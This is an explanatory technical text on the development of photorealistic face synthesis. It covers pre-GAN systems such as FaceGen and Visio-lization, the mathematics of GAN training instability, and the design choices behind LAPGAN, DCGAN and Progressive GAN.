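A few systems before 2014 made faces of people who do not exist. By 2003, the company Singular Inversions was selling FaceGen, a program for designing 3D heads. Like the morphable model, FaceGen describes a face by a fixed set of parameters. A user can randomise them to get a new person and then adjust the apparent age, gender or ethnicity. The user can turn and light the resulting 3D head freely and use it in a game or animation, but it looks like a computer model.

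*Visio-lization* (Mohammed, Prince and Kautz, 2009) produced faces that looked much more like photographs. The researchers marked 12 to 68 points by hand on each of 2,000 photographs. A program used these points to align the faces, then divided each into a grid of 9×9 overlapping patches.

Their first method built a new face from patches. It chose a patch at random for the top left corner and then worked towards the bottom right. At each position it searched 24,000 patches from that part of the face, found the 100 or so that best matched the patches already in place, and picked one of them at random. Every small area of the result looked right, but because each patch had to match only its neighbours, hair colour, sex or race could change gradually across one face. Mohammed and colleagues called these "Frankenstein" images.

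The second method was close to eigenfaces. It learned an average face and eight components from 1,500 small photographs, then made new faces by drawing random weights for the components. Each face looked like one person but was blurry. The final system combined the two methods. It made a blurry face first, then chose patches that matched both their neighbours and the blurry face. It also took corresponding patches on the left and right from the same person, since people notice small differences between the eyes.

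A single bell-shaped distribution that covers both front and side photographs also covers everything between them, so the system produced impossible mixtures of the two views. Mohammed and colleagues solved this by giving each group of photographs its own average and components.

After several weeks of preparatory computing on one processor, the system made a face in one or two seconds. Mohammed and colleagues checked that the faces were new by tracing each patch to its source. Even a single eye or mouth usually combined patches from photographs of several people, and the nearest training photograph did not resemble the result.

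In informal trials with two seconds of viewing, people found it hard to tell the best examples from photographs. This evidence is limited because the trials were informal, the claim covers only the best examples, and Mohammed and colleagues give no numbers. They also show failures, including a flawed ear, a broken chin and blurry hair. They judged their faces better than random ones from FaceGen, but they chose the examples themselves and conceded that FaceGen's 3D models are more flexible. The system could not make Asian or African faces, or faces with glasses, because the database had too few of them.

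### Did photorealistic faces begin with GANs?

The older methods and the GANs of 2014 to 2018 have different strengths.

| | Digital actors in film and research | Statistical face models | GANs, 2014 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Convincing in medium shots by 2008 | FaceGen looks artificial; the best Visio-lization faces could pass for photographs at a glance | Small and grey in 2014, detailed portraits by 2017 |
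| Control | Light, camera and expression, all set exactly | Shape, colour, pose and light in 3D models; Visio-lization can redraw chosen regions | Mostly indirect, through changes to the latent code |
| New identities | No, copies or altered versions of real actors | Yes | Yes |
| Human labour per face | From about 7.5 person-months to a reported 200 person-years | Almost none once the system exists | Almost none once the system exists |
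| Motion | Speech and acting | 3D models can turn and change expression; Visio-lization makes still images | Still images |

Photorealistic computer-made faces predate GANs. *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, released more than five years before the first GAN paper, showed one giving an acting performance. GANs still could not do this at the end of 2018, since their smooth sequences between two latent codes only turned one person into another.

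The narrower claim that GANs were the first to make realistic faces of new people without an artist is harder to judge. Visio-lization did this in 2009, at least in its best results seen briefly, and its colour faces with hair look better than the first GAN samples from five years later. The 2014 panel therefore shows where GANs started, not the state of face synthesis at the time. If the row began with the best automatically generated new face of 2009, quality would drop in 2014 and the improvement by 2018 would be smaller.

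GANs still had some advantages over Visio-lization. Goodfellow and colleagues did not need to cut faces into patches or design separate methods for overall structure and fine detail, because one training procedure learned both. The same procedure worked on digits and other photographs, while Mohammed and colleagues relied on every face having eyes, a nose and a mouth in known places, and expected houses and chairs to be harder. GANs did need some manual preparation, since Karras and colleagues also used marked eye and mouth positions to align their training photographs.

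The clearest advance came in 2017 with Progressive GAN, which generated large numbers of 1024×1024 portraits of people who do not exist, without an artist working on any of them. Digital actors were realistic, but each took months or years of labour. FaceGen could produce new identities, but its faces lacked realism. Visio-lization came closest to combining realism with new identities, but its evidence is an informal two-second trial, whereas researchers later ran controlled tests on GAN faces.

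## What the mathematics of adversarial training explains

Progressive GAN and StyleGAN both depend on research into why GAN training so often fails. Progressive GAN's usual loss function came from an argument about distances between distributions. The StyleGAN networks that generated the FFHQ faces were trained with a penalty first tested on a GAN with only two weights.

### What the 2014 proof assumes

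Suppose that the generator stands still and the discriminator gives every image its best possible score, $D^*$. Goodfellow and colleagues put $D^*$ into the formula for the training game and found

$$\max_D V(D,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{m(x)}$$

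It is 0 for identical distributions and $\log 2$, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap.

For example, half of the photographs might show dark hair and half fair hair, with no other differences, while the generator makes only dark-haired faces. The JSD is then about 0.22 and $V$ about −0.95. If the generator learns to make both colours equally often, the JSD falls to 0 and $V$ to −1.39. Training against an optimal discriminator therefore pulls the generated faces towards the distribution of the photographs.

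The proof that training gets there rests on three assumptions:

- The discriminator can represent any function and reaches its optimum before every generator update.
- Each update makes a small change to the distribution $p_g$ itself.
- The averages in $V$ cover the whole distribution of photographs, not a finite collection.

Under these assumptions, the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Real training adjusts the generator's weights, and the quantity is not bowl-shaped as a function of those weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on the good performance of neural networks in practice.

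### Why a very good discriminator stops the training

In practice, the generator's updates often got worse as the discriminator improved, although according to the proof a better discriminator should train the generator better. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explained why.

DCGAN's latent code has 100 numbers, so its images can vary in at most 100 independent directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions. They form a thin set, like a thread in a room. Photographs of faces probably do too, since almost no arrangement of pixels looks like a face. Two such sets may cross, but their overlap is almost always negligible. Outside that overlap, a perfect discriminator can give every photograph 1 and every generated image 0. Its score is also flat around nearly every image, so its gradient is zero and the generator learns nothing.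 The JSD stays at $\log 2$ however close the two sets are.

A real discriminator is only close to perfect. If $\epsilon$ bounds its distance from the perfect one, in both scores and slopes, the gradient of the original loss is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ this is about $0.01M$, and it shrinks further as the discriminator improves.

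Arjovsky and Bottou tested this by training DCGANs for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, freezing each generator, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the longest-trained generator, whose samples looked good. After 4,000 updates the gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude in what they call the best case. GANs could still train because the discriminator usually gets only one update per round and stays far from perfect.

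The practical loss, which uses $\log D$, avoids vanishing gradients but has its own problem. If the two distributions overlap and the discriminator is optimal, the generator's updates reduce

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

The minus sign means that part of each update pushes the distributions apart. The KL term also penalizes unrealistic images more than missing kinds of image. In the hair example, it is 0.69 when the generator makes only dark hair, but it would be infinite if one generated image in ten were television static, which never occurs among the photographs. Arjovsky and Bottou concluded that this explains why GANs make good-looking images but drop modes. It is at most a partial explanation, because it requires the overlap between distributions that they had just argued is missing, and Goodfellow had already seen mode collapse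 with several other losses.

Karras and colleagues wrote in 2017 that high resolution makes generated images easier to tell from photographs, "drastically amplifying the gradient problem". Large images also take up more memory, which forces smaller batches and makes training less stable. *Kernel-Guided Training of Implicit Generative Models with Stability Guarantees* (2019) notes, by analogy, that two lines are easier to separate than two planes in three-dimensional space. A generator that takes 100 numbers as input can vary its images in at most 100 directions, whatever their size, while a 1024×1024 colour image has more than three million dimensions. A perfect discriminator already exists at 64×64, so higher resolution probably affects how quickly a real network gets close to it.

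### The Wasserstein loss and the gradient penalty

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, which still changes when the distributions do not overlap. This distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to move a pile of earth shaped like one distribution into the shape of the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance moved.

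In one example, the real data lie on a vertical line and the generated data lie on a parallel line a distance $\theta$ away.

| $\theta$ | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the generated line closer lowers the Wasserstein distance steadily, whereas the JSD gives no sign of progress until the lines coincide.

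Nobody can compute the cheapest way to move millions of images directly, but a theorem gives the same distance in another form:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$ (1-Lipschitz) means that the scores of two images can't differ by more than the distance between the images. The discriminator serves as $f$ and can return any number instead of a probability. In the example, the best $f$ falls by 1 for every unit of distance from the real line, so the generator gets a gradient of the same size at any distance.

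To limit the slope, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every discriminator weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. They called this a "clearly terrible way" to do it and invited others to improve on it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped discriminators learned overly simple functions, and that gradients exploded or vanished in 12-layer networks. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, and the discriminator in their version, WGAN-GP, minimises

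$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim p_g}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a photograph and a generated image, and $\lambda = 10$. A slope of 1 adds no penalty, and a slope of 1.5 adds a penalty of 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The penalty is applied along these lines because the ideal discriminator has slope 1 between each generated image and the photograph it is matched with in the plan that moves generated images to photographs with the smallest average distance. The program pairs images at random instead, so the penalty only approximates the ideal condition.

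### A GAN with one weight in each network

The case for the Wasserstein loss assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update, but WGAN-GP updates it only five times. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies training with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update, using a GAN small enough to follow by hand. Every real example is the number 0, the generator always produces $\theta$, and the discriminator gives $x$ the score $\psi x$.

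With a linear loss and no limit on the slope, the discriminator's update raises the real score minus the generated score, $-\psi\theta$, while the generator's update raises $\psi\theta$. If both weights change at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, each update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - 0.1\,\theta$$

(Mescheder and colleagues use the opposite sign for $\psi$, which gives a mirror image of the same path.)

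Training should end at $\theta = 0$ and $\psi = 0$. If the generator starts at $\theta = 1$ and the slope at $\psi = 0$, the slope becomes negative, so scores rise in the direction of 0 and the generator moves that way. But the slope is steep when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The slope then reverses and the generator swings back. Every update multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by 1.01, so after 100 updates the distance from the end point has grown from 1 to $1.01^{50}$, about 1.64. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it, and updating the networks in turn makes them loop endlessly.

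Once the generator sits exactly on the data, nothing in the loss pushes the slope back to zero. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with images. The discriminator can keep a slope that points away from the thin set of photographs at no cost to its score, and that slope drives the generator off the set. Their remedy, the R1 penalty, charges the discriminator for any slope at real images:

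$$R_1(\psi) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla D_\psi(x)\|^2\right]$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. R1 pulls the slope towards 0, whereas the WGAN-GP penalty pulls it towards 1. In the example the slope is $\psi$, so the penalty is $\gamma\psi^2/2$ and the discriminator's update becomes

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - 0.1\,(\theta + \gamma\psi)$$

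Here are the two versions with $\gamma = 1$ for R1:

| Updates | Plain: $\theta$ | Plain: $\psi$ | Plain: distance | R1: $\theta$ | R1: $\psi$ | R1: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.57 | −0.88 | 1.05 | 0.67 | −0.57 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 100 | −1.41 | 0.85 | 1.64 | −0.007 | −0.003 | 0.008 |

Mescheder and colleagues also proved that larger GANs trained with R1 converge if training starts close enough to equilibrium and uses small enough learning rates. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. Nobody can check these conditions for a face generator, so the theorem is a reason to try R1 but doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

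On the small example, Wasserstein GANs with clipping and WGAN-GP both kept circling the end point. With a slope limited to 1, the discriminator's ideal slope jumps between −1 and 1 whenever the generator crosses 0, and a few small updates cannot follow the jump. Separate learning rates, which had improved DCGAN's FID on celebrity faces, did not help either. The $\log D$ loss does converge if the updates are infinitely small, but extremely slowly. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) found the same circling with a newer loss, RpGAN, when it was used without a penalty.

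### Can a finite discriminator detect missing faces?

A GAN could converge and still make too few kinds of face. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proved that a discriminator of limited size may be unable to detect this. A network with $p$ weights can represent only a limited number of substantially different scoring rules. On a large enough random sample of faces, every one of these rules gives nearly the same average score as it gives on all faces. A generator that produced only the faces in that sample would therefore score nearly the same as real faces on average.

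A list of about $p/\epsilon^2$ images, leaving out constants and logarithms, is enough for a generator to fool a discriminator with $p$ weights. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in average score that the discriminator could find between real and generated images. With a million weights and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the list has 100 million images, too many for anyone to notice the repetition by looking. Fewer images may be enough, since this is an upper limit. Extra training photographs don't help, because the limit depends on the discriminator's size. The result also applies to Wasserstein GANs, since their discriminators are finite networks too. It shows only that such a generator could exist, not that training finds one.

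Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, therefore measured the variety of real GANs with a test based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above one half, although there are 365 possible days. Repeats become likely once the group is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities. For faces the test works like this:

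1. Generate a batch of faces.
2. Have a program find the 20 pairs whose pixels differ least.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any of them show practically the same face.
4. Repeat with more batches. If at least half of the batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate, the generator makes at most about $s^2$ different faces.

They trained the GANs on CelebA, which has just over 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 people.

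| System | Batch size at which duplicates become likely | Implied number of faces |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | about 400 | under 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, a mixture of three DCGANs | about 400 | under 160,000 |
| ALI, a GAN that also learns to turn images into codes | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

DCGAN's count of distinct faces is smaller than its training set, but it had not simply memorised the training photographs, because those nearest to the duplicates looked different from them. When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator, the count grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits the theory, but they call their experiment a crude first test.

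The birthday paradox test can mislead if a generator makes a few faces very often. If one face had a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 would probably contain duplicates however varied the other faces were. Arora and Zhang reply that such a generator would be faulty anyway. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) also found duplicates, in batches of 250 of its 128×128 faces. This implies about 60,000 distinct faces, three times the size of its training set. It used a face recognition network to compare faces, so its count is not directly comparable with the others. None of these figures applies to Progressive GAN or StyleGAN.

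### Gains from theory and gains from trial

The Wasserstein loss is the main case in which theory came before a practical gain. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on 32×32 photographs, once with the standard loss and once with WGAN-GP, a form of the Wasserstein loss. They compared the results using the Inception score, which uses a classifier to judge whether images are recognisable and varied (higher is better). WGAN-GP passed a score of 5 with 189 designs and the standard loss with 42. They warn that they chose the range of designs to show where their method works. On the same design, the two losses gave images of similar quality, so the benefit was mostly being able to use more designs. Karras and colleagues still used WGAN-GP for StyleGAN's celebrity faces in 2018.

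The original argument does not fully explain this success, because real discriminators are neither optimal nor unlimited in size. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP failed on their example but had worked well in practice, including in Progressive GAN, and they leave the reason to future research. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the Wasserstein loss does not remove mode collapse.

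Theory and results agree better for R1. Analysis of the small example suggested penalizing slope, and R1 then allowed stable training on CelebA-HQ at 1024×1024, where training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse. Its advantage over the other methods was slight in two-dimensional tests, where the distance to the real data can be measured.

Other gains came from trial and error. Goodfellow and colleagues adopted the $\log D$ loss in 2014, three years before Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what it minimises. DCGAN's design also came before that analysis. Sharma (2023), in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks*, considers more stable training DCGAN's biggest contribution. Theory helps explain the difficulty that progressive growing addresses, but no theorem implied that starting at 4×4 pixels would overcome it.

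Theory identified a weakness in the variety of GAN samples but did not supply a reliable fix. Arora and colleagues proposed mixtures of several GANs, which raised the Inception score on small photographs from 7.16 to 7.72. In the birthday test on faces, however, a mixture of three DCGANs did no better than a single DCGAN.

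## Experiments that made large faces trainable, 2015 to 2017

Researchers increased the width of GAN faces from 48 pixels to 1024 mostly by changing the network design or the training procedure, looking at the images and keeping what worked. LAPGAN, from June 2015, built an image in steps with a chain of small GANs. DCGAN, five months later, used a single GAN. Progressive GAN also used a single GAN but trained it in steps.

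### LAPGAN's image pyramid

The original GAN coped with small images such as handwritten digits but not with large ones. Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, divided the job with a Laplacian pyramid, an older way of storing a picture as one tiny version plus a series of corrections. To build a pyramid, a program blurs the image, halves its size, enlarges the small copy again and subtracts it from the original. The difference contains the detail lost in shrinking. The program then does the same to the small copy. In symbols, with $I_k$ for the image after $k$ halvings, $u$ for enlarging and $h_k$ for the difference,

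$$h_k = I_k - u(I_{k+1}), \qquad I_k = u(I_{k+1}) + h_k$$

If shrinking averages neighbouring pairs of pixels and enlarging repeats each value, a row with values 10, 14, 20 and 24 shrinks to 12, 22 and enlarges to 12, 12, 22, 22. The original row minus the enlarged copy is −2, 2, −2, 2, and adding this difference to the enlarged copy restores the row.

LAPGAN has a separate GAN for each resolution. To make a 64×64 picture, the first generator turns random numbers into an 8×8 image. The second takes that image enlarged to 16×16, along with new random numbers, and produces a difference to add to the enlarged image. Two more generators do the same at 32×32 and 64×64, so none has to learn more than one doubling. Each GAN trains independently, on photographs shrunk to its own size, with a discriminator that receives the difference together with the enlarged copy.

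Denton and colleagues showed 15 volunteers pictures of animals and vehicles, about 32 pixels wide, for between 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds, and collected about 10,000 answers on whether each was real. The volunteers judged as real around 40% of the pictures from a LAPGAN that also received the type of object as an input, at most 10% of those from a standard GAN, and over 90% of the photographs. The test did not include faces.

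Because the levels were trained separately, no discriminator ever compared a finished picture with a photograph, and nothing in training corrected errors that built up along the chain. Radford and colleagues complained that LAPGAN's objects looked "wobbly" for this reason. The 64×64 scenes of towers, bedrooms and churches also started from real photographs reduced to 4×4 pixels, so their rough layout came from those photographs. Denton and colleagues chose this method to show how many different pictures the system could draw from one starting point.

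### DCGAN's five rules

Radford and colleagues went back to one generator and one discriminator. They used convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across a picture and compute a weighted sum at every position, so the same weights can detect or draw an edge anywhere. Earlier attempts to scale up GANs with such layers had failed. After "extensive model exploration", they found a family of designs that trained stably on several sets of photographs, and they summarised the designs in five rules.

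| Rule | Reason that Radford and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Replace pooling layers, which shrink a grid by a fixed rule, with convolutions that skip positions (discriminator) or fill in new ones (generator) | The networks learn their own way of shrinking and enlarging |
| Use batch normalization in both networks, except in the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first | Deep generators otherwise collapsed to a single output; using it in every layer made the samples oscillate |
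| Remove hidden layers that connect every input to every output | A common replacement, averaging each feature over the whole picture, was stable but slow; linking the convolutions directly to the input and output was a middle way |
| In the generator, use ReLU, which turns negative values into 0, and tanh, which squeezes values between −1 and 1, in the last layer | With a bounded output, the generator learned faster to cover the range of colours in the photographs |
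| In the discriminator, use leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them | It worked well, especially at higher resolution |

The last reason is only an observation. A plausible explanation is that the generator learns only from the gradient that comes through the discriminator, and ordinary ReLU passes no gradient where its input is negative. DCGAN's leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by 0.2, so some gradient gets through there too.

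The training settings mattered too. Radford and colleagues used Adam, a common method that scales each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient and adds momentum, a running average of past gradients. They found the recommended learning rate of 0.001 too high and used 0.0002. They also cut momentum from 0.9 to 0.5, because 0.9 made training oscillate. At 0.9, an update still gives 35% weight to the running average from ten updates earlier ($0.9^{10}$), against 0.1% at 0.5. In the GAN with one weight in each network, the right direction keeps reversing, so old gradients soon point the wrong way, which suggests why high momentum hurts.

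Radford and colleagues did not publish tests removing the rules one at a time, so their paper doesn't show how much each rule contributes. They also report that part of the network still sometimes collapsed into a single oscillating pattern during long training runs.

Later experiments support some of DCGAN's rules and contradict others. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, found that using momentum or normalization layers often makes training fail. DCGAN's way of enlarging images and its tanh output reduced image quality but did little harm to stability. The enlarging layers can leave a checkerboard pattern, which simple interpolation between pixels avoids.

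The most surprising reversal concerns batch normalization, which Radford and colleagues called critical but Huang and colleagues say often cripples training, because it makes the result for one image depend on the others in the batch. Their loss, like the gradient penalties of 2017 and 2018, assumes that the discriminator handles each image separately. DCGAN had no such penalty, so batch normalization may have partly served the same purpose. Mescheder and colleagues describe a case in which a GAN converges without a penalty. If the discriminator's final features vary independently enough across the photographs, any remaining slope in the discriminator changes the scores of some photographs, and the loss pushes that slope back to zero. They suggest that this may partly explain DCGAN's success, but they do not know when it happens with real images.

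### Arithmetic on faces

The demonstration with glasses copied a known result about words. Researchers had represented words as lists of numbers and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came closest to "queen". Radford and colleagues asked whether latent codes for faces behave the same way.

They also did the same arithmetic on the pictures' pixels for comparison. This produced noisy, overlapping faces because the eyes and mouths were in different places, the same problem that blurs mixtures of eigenfaces. Arithmetic on the codes gave a clean face, and adding a little random noise to the resulting code gave eight more faces of the same kind.

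In a second demonstration, they averaged the codes of faces looking left and of faces looking right, and used the two averages to define a "turn" direction. They report that adding steps along this direction to the codes of random faces reliably turned the heads, although the generator had been trained without pose labels. Both demonstrations are pictures without a success count, so they show that the generator arranged some features of faces in an orderly way but not how often the arithmetic fails.

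### Growing the networks from 4×4 to 1024×1024

A 64×64 image of a face shows recognisable features but no pores or separate hairs. Karras and colleagues wanted to generate images with 256 times as many pixels, although large images cause gradient and memory problems.

Like LAPGAN, their solution works from low resolution to high, but it uses a single generator and a single discriminator. Training starts with photographs shrunk to 4×4 pixels and networks with only a few layers. Once these have learned the rough distribution of colours, a new block of layers doubles the generator's output to 8×8, and a matching block lets the discriminator take 8×8 images. Eight doublings in total bring the output to 1024×1024. The earlier layers keep training throughout, and the discriminator scores the whole picture at every stage, unlike LAPGAN's discriminators.

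A new block starts with random weights, so connecting it abruptly would feed noise into networks that already work. Karras and colleagues fade it in:

$$x = (1-\alpha)\,u(x_{\text{old}}) + \alpha\,x_{\text{new}}$$

Here $x_{\text{old}}$ is the small image from the trained layers, $u$ doubles its width and height by repeating each pixel, and $x_{\text{new}}$ is the image from the new block. The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. If a pixel is 100 in the enlarged old image and 140 in the new one, the blended pixel is 110 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 140 at $\alpha = 1$. The discriminator's new layers fade in the same way. The photographs also fade from a blocky enlargement to the sharper version, because otherwise the discriminator could recognise them by their extra detail.

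Karras and colleagues trained their networks at 4×4 pixels until the discriminator had processed 800,000 photographs, counting repeats. They then faded in each new block over 800,000 photographs and trained for another 800,000 to let the networks settle. The table shows when training at each resolution starts.

| Image size | Fade-in starts after | Fade-in ends after | Images per batch | New weights in the generator |
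|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | – | – | 16 | 6.6 million |
| 8×8 | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 16 | 4.8 million |
| 16×16 | 2.4 million | 3.2 million | 16 | 4.8 million |
| 32×32 | 4.0 million | 4.8 million | 16 | 4.8 million |
| 64×64 | 5.6 million | 6.4 million | 16 | 1.8 million |
| 128×128 | 7.2 million | 8.0 million | 16 | 443,000 |
| 256×256 | 8.8 million | 9.6 million | 14 | 111,000 |
| 512×512 | 10.4 million | 11.2 million | 6 | 27,000 |
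| 1024×1024 | 12.0 million | 12.8 million | 3 | 7,000 |

About nine tenths of the generator's 23.1 million weights are in the layers up to 32×32. The last block adds only 7,000 weights, but each of its main layers computes 16.8 million values per image, compared with 8,192 for a layer at 4×4. The large sizes therefore account for most of the computation and memory use. Progressive growing trains most of the weights while the images are still small and need little of either.

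Karras and colleagues argue informally that progressive growing helps because small images contain fewer kinds of variation, so the first task is easy, and each later stage adds only slightly finer detail. Their measurements at 128×128 fit this explanation. With progressive growing, the coarse structure of the faces matched the photographs early and stayed matched while finer levels caught up one by one. Without it, all levels improved together and ended up matching less well.

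### Minibatch standard deviation, equalised learning rate and pixelwise normalization

Karras and colleagues found that mode collapse usually developed over about a dozen batches. The discriminator overshot, which gave the generator exaggerated gradients, and the values inside both networks then escalated. They added three techniques, one to encourage variety and two to keep the networks in balance.

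**Minibatch standard deviation** lets the discriminator detect a lack of variety, which it cannot do when it scores images one at a time. A layer near the end of the discriminator calculates the standard deviation of each feature at each position across the batch, averages the results into one number, and adds that number as an extra feature. If a batch contains 16 copies of one face, the number is 0, which never happens with different photographs, so the discriminator can learn to reject the batch. This technique simplified minibatch discrimination, an earlier method that had its own weights to learn.

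The measured benefit for variety was small. In a test with 1,000 possible combinations of digits and a deliberately tiny discriminator, the generator covered an average of 881 combinations with the technique and 857 without it over eight runs. The standard deviations were 39 and 50, so the difference could easily be chance.

**Equalised learning rate** makes all layers learn at a similar speed. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the weight's size. Under the usual initialisation rule, weights start at about 0.02 in a 3×3 layer with 512 input features and about 0.12 in one with 16. With a learning rate of 0.001, an update changes the smaller weights by about 5% and the larger ones by less than 1%. Karras and colleagues instead start every stored weight at a typical size of 1 and multiply it by a fixed constant for its layer whenever the network runs. Each update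 then changes every weight by about 0.1%.

**Pixelwise normalization** stops the escalation in the generator. After each 3×3 convolution, a program rescales the list of features at every pixel:

$$b_{x,y} = \frac{a_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_{x,y}^{j}\right)^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $a_{x,y}$ is the list of $N$ features at position $(x,y)$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With two features, (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13), and (30, 40) becomes the same, so a tenfold increase in the signal disappears. It does not depend on the rest of the batch, unlike batch normalization. Karras and colleagues were surprised that such a heavy constraint did no harm, and say that with most datasets it changed little.

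### The ablation at 128×128

Karras and colleagues measured what each part contributed by adding them one at a time and training on CelebA faces at 128×128. They scored the results with sliced Wasserstein distance, an estimate of the earth mover's distance between small patches of generated and real images, averaged over several levels of detail. The figures below are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it, except that minibatch standard deviation replaces minibatch discrimination.

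| Configuration | CelebA faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the WGAN-GP training set-up of Gulrajani and colleagues | 9.28 | 11.25 |
| Progressive growing | 4.28 | 7.60 |
| Batch of 16 instead of 64 | 46.23 | 49.52 |
| New training settings, no batch or layer normalization | 8.07 | 6.54 |
| Minibatch discrimination (tried, then replaced) | 9.84 | 8.43 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 7.04 | 6.48 |
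| Equalised learning rate | 4.39 | 4.02 |
| Pixelwise normalization | 3.56 | 4.01 |
| Full-size network, longer training | 2.96 | 3.31 |

Progressive growing cut the distance on faces by more than half. Reducing the batch from 64 images to 16 then made the distance almost eleven times worse, and the images looked unnatural. A batch of 64 does not fit in memory at high resolution, and at 1024×1024 Karras and colleagues could use only 3 images per batch. Progressive growing with the standard settings of the time had already failed with 16 at a much smaller image size, so it would probably not have been enough to produce megapixel faces.

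Batch normalization in the baseline's generator is one likely reason for the failure. It estimates the average of each feature from the batch, and the error of that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of independent samples. For a feature with one value per image, the error is 0.125 standard deviations with 64 images, 0.25 with 16 and 0.58 with 3. The ablation does not isolate this cause, because the next row removes the normalization layers and also changes other settings. The baseline updated the discriminator five times for each generator update, while the final system updates it once.

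The later steps mostly repaired the damage from the small batch. Together they brought the score on faces to 3.56, only 17% better than progressive growing alone with a batch of 64. The gain on bedrooms was larger, from 7.60 to 4.01. Equalised learning rate contributed the most after the change of settings, while pixelwise normalization helped on faces and made no difference on bedrooms. Minibatch standard deviation improved the coarsest level of detail on faces from 11.84 to 5.71 but worsened the finest from 9.20 to 13.94.

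The full system at 1024×1024 reached an FID of 7.30 on CelebA-HQ. Progressive growing did not depend on the Wasserstein loss. Karras and colleagues also generated megapixel faces with another loss, although they had to add noise inside the discriminator to keep training stable.

### The speed test

Progressive growing also saves time, because the early stages need little computation. On one graphics processor, a run that ended at 1024×1024 processed about 6.4 million photographs in 96 hours. Karras and colleagues extrapolated from an unfinished run that training at full size from the start would take about 520 hours, or 5.4 times as long.

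This compares the number of images processed, not the quality of the results. The two methods are equally fast at full size, processing about 12,300 images an hour if the extrapolation is right. In 96 hours, the progressive run could have processed at most 1.2 million images at 1024×1024, so at least 5.2 million of its images were smaller.

The test must also have used a shorter schedule than the published one, which would still be training at 64×64 after 6.4 million images. The comparison at 128×128 is a better measure of the practical benefit, since progressive growing roughly halved the training time there and gave a better result. Karras and colleagues claim that the method reaches comparable quality 2 to 6 times faster, depending on the final resolution.

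### How much the ablation proves

Karras and colleagues designed the ablation to exaggerate differences by using a smaller network and stopping each run after 10 million photographs, before training had finished. A method that learns faster looks better under these conditions, even if a slower one would eventually catch up. For progressive growing, they also show training curves, which suggest that it improves the final result as well as the training speed.

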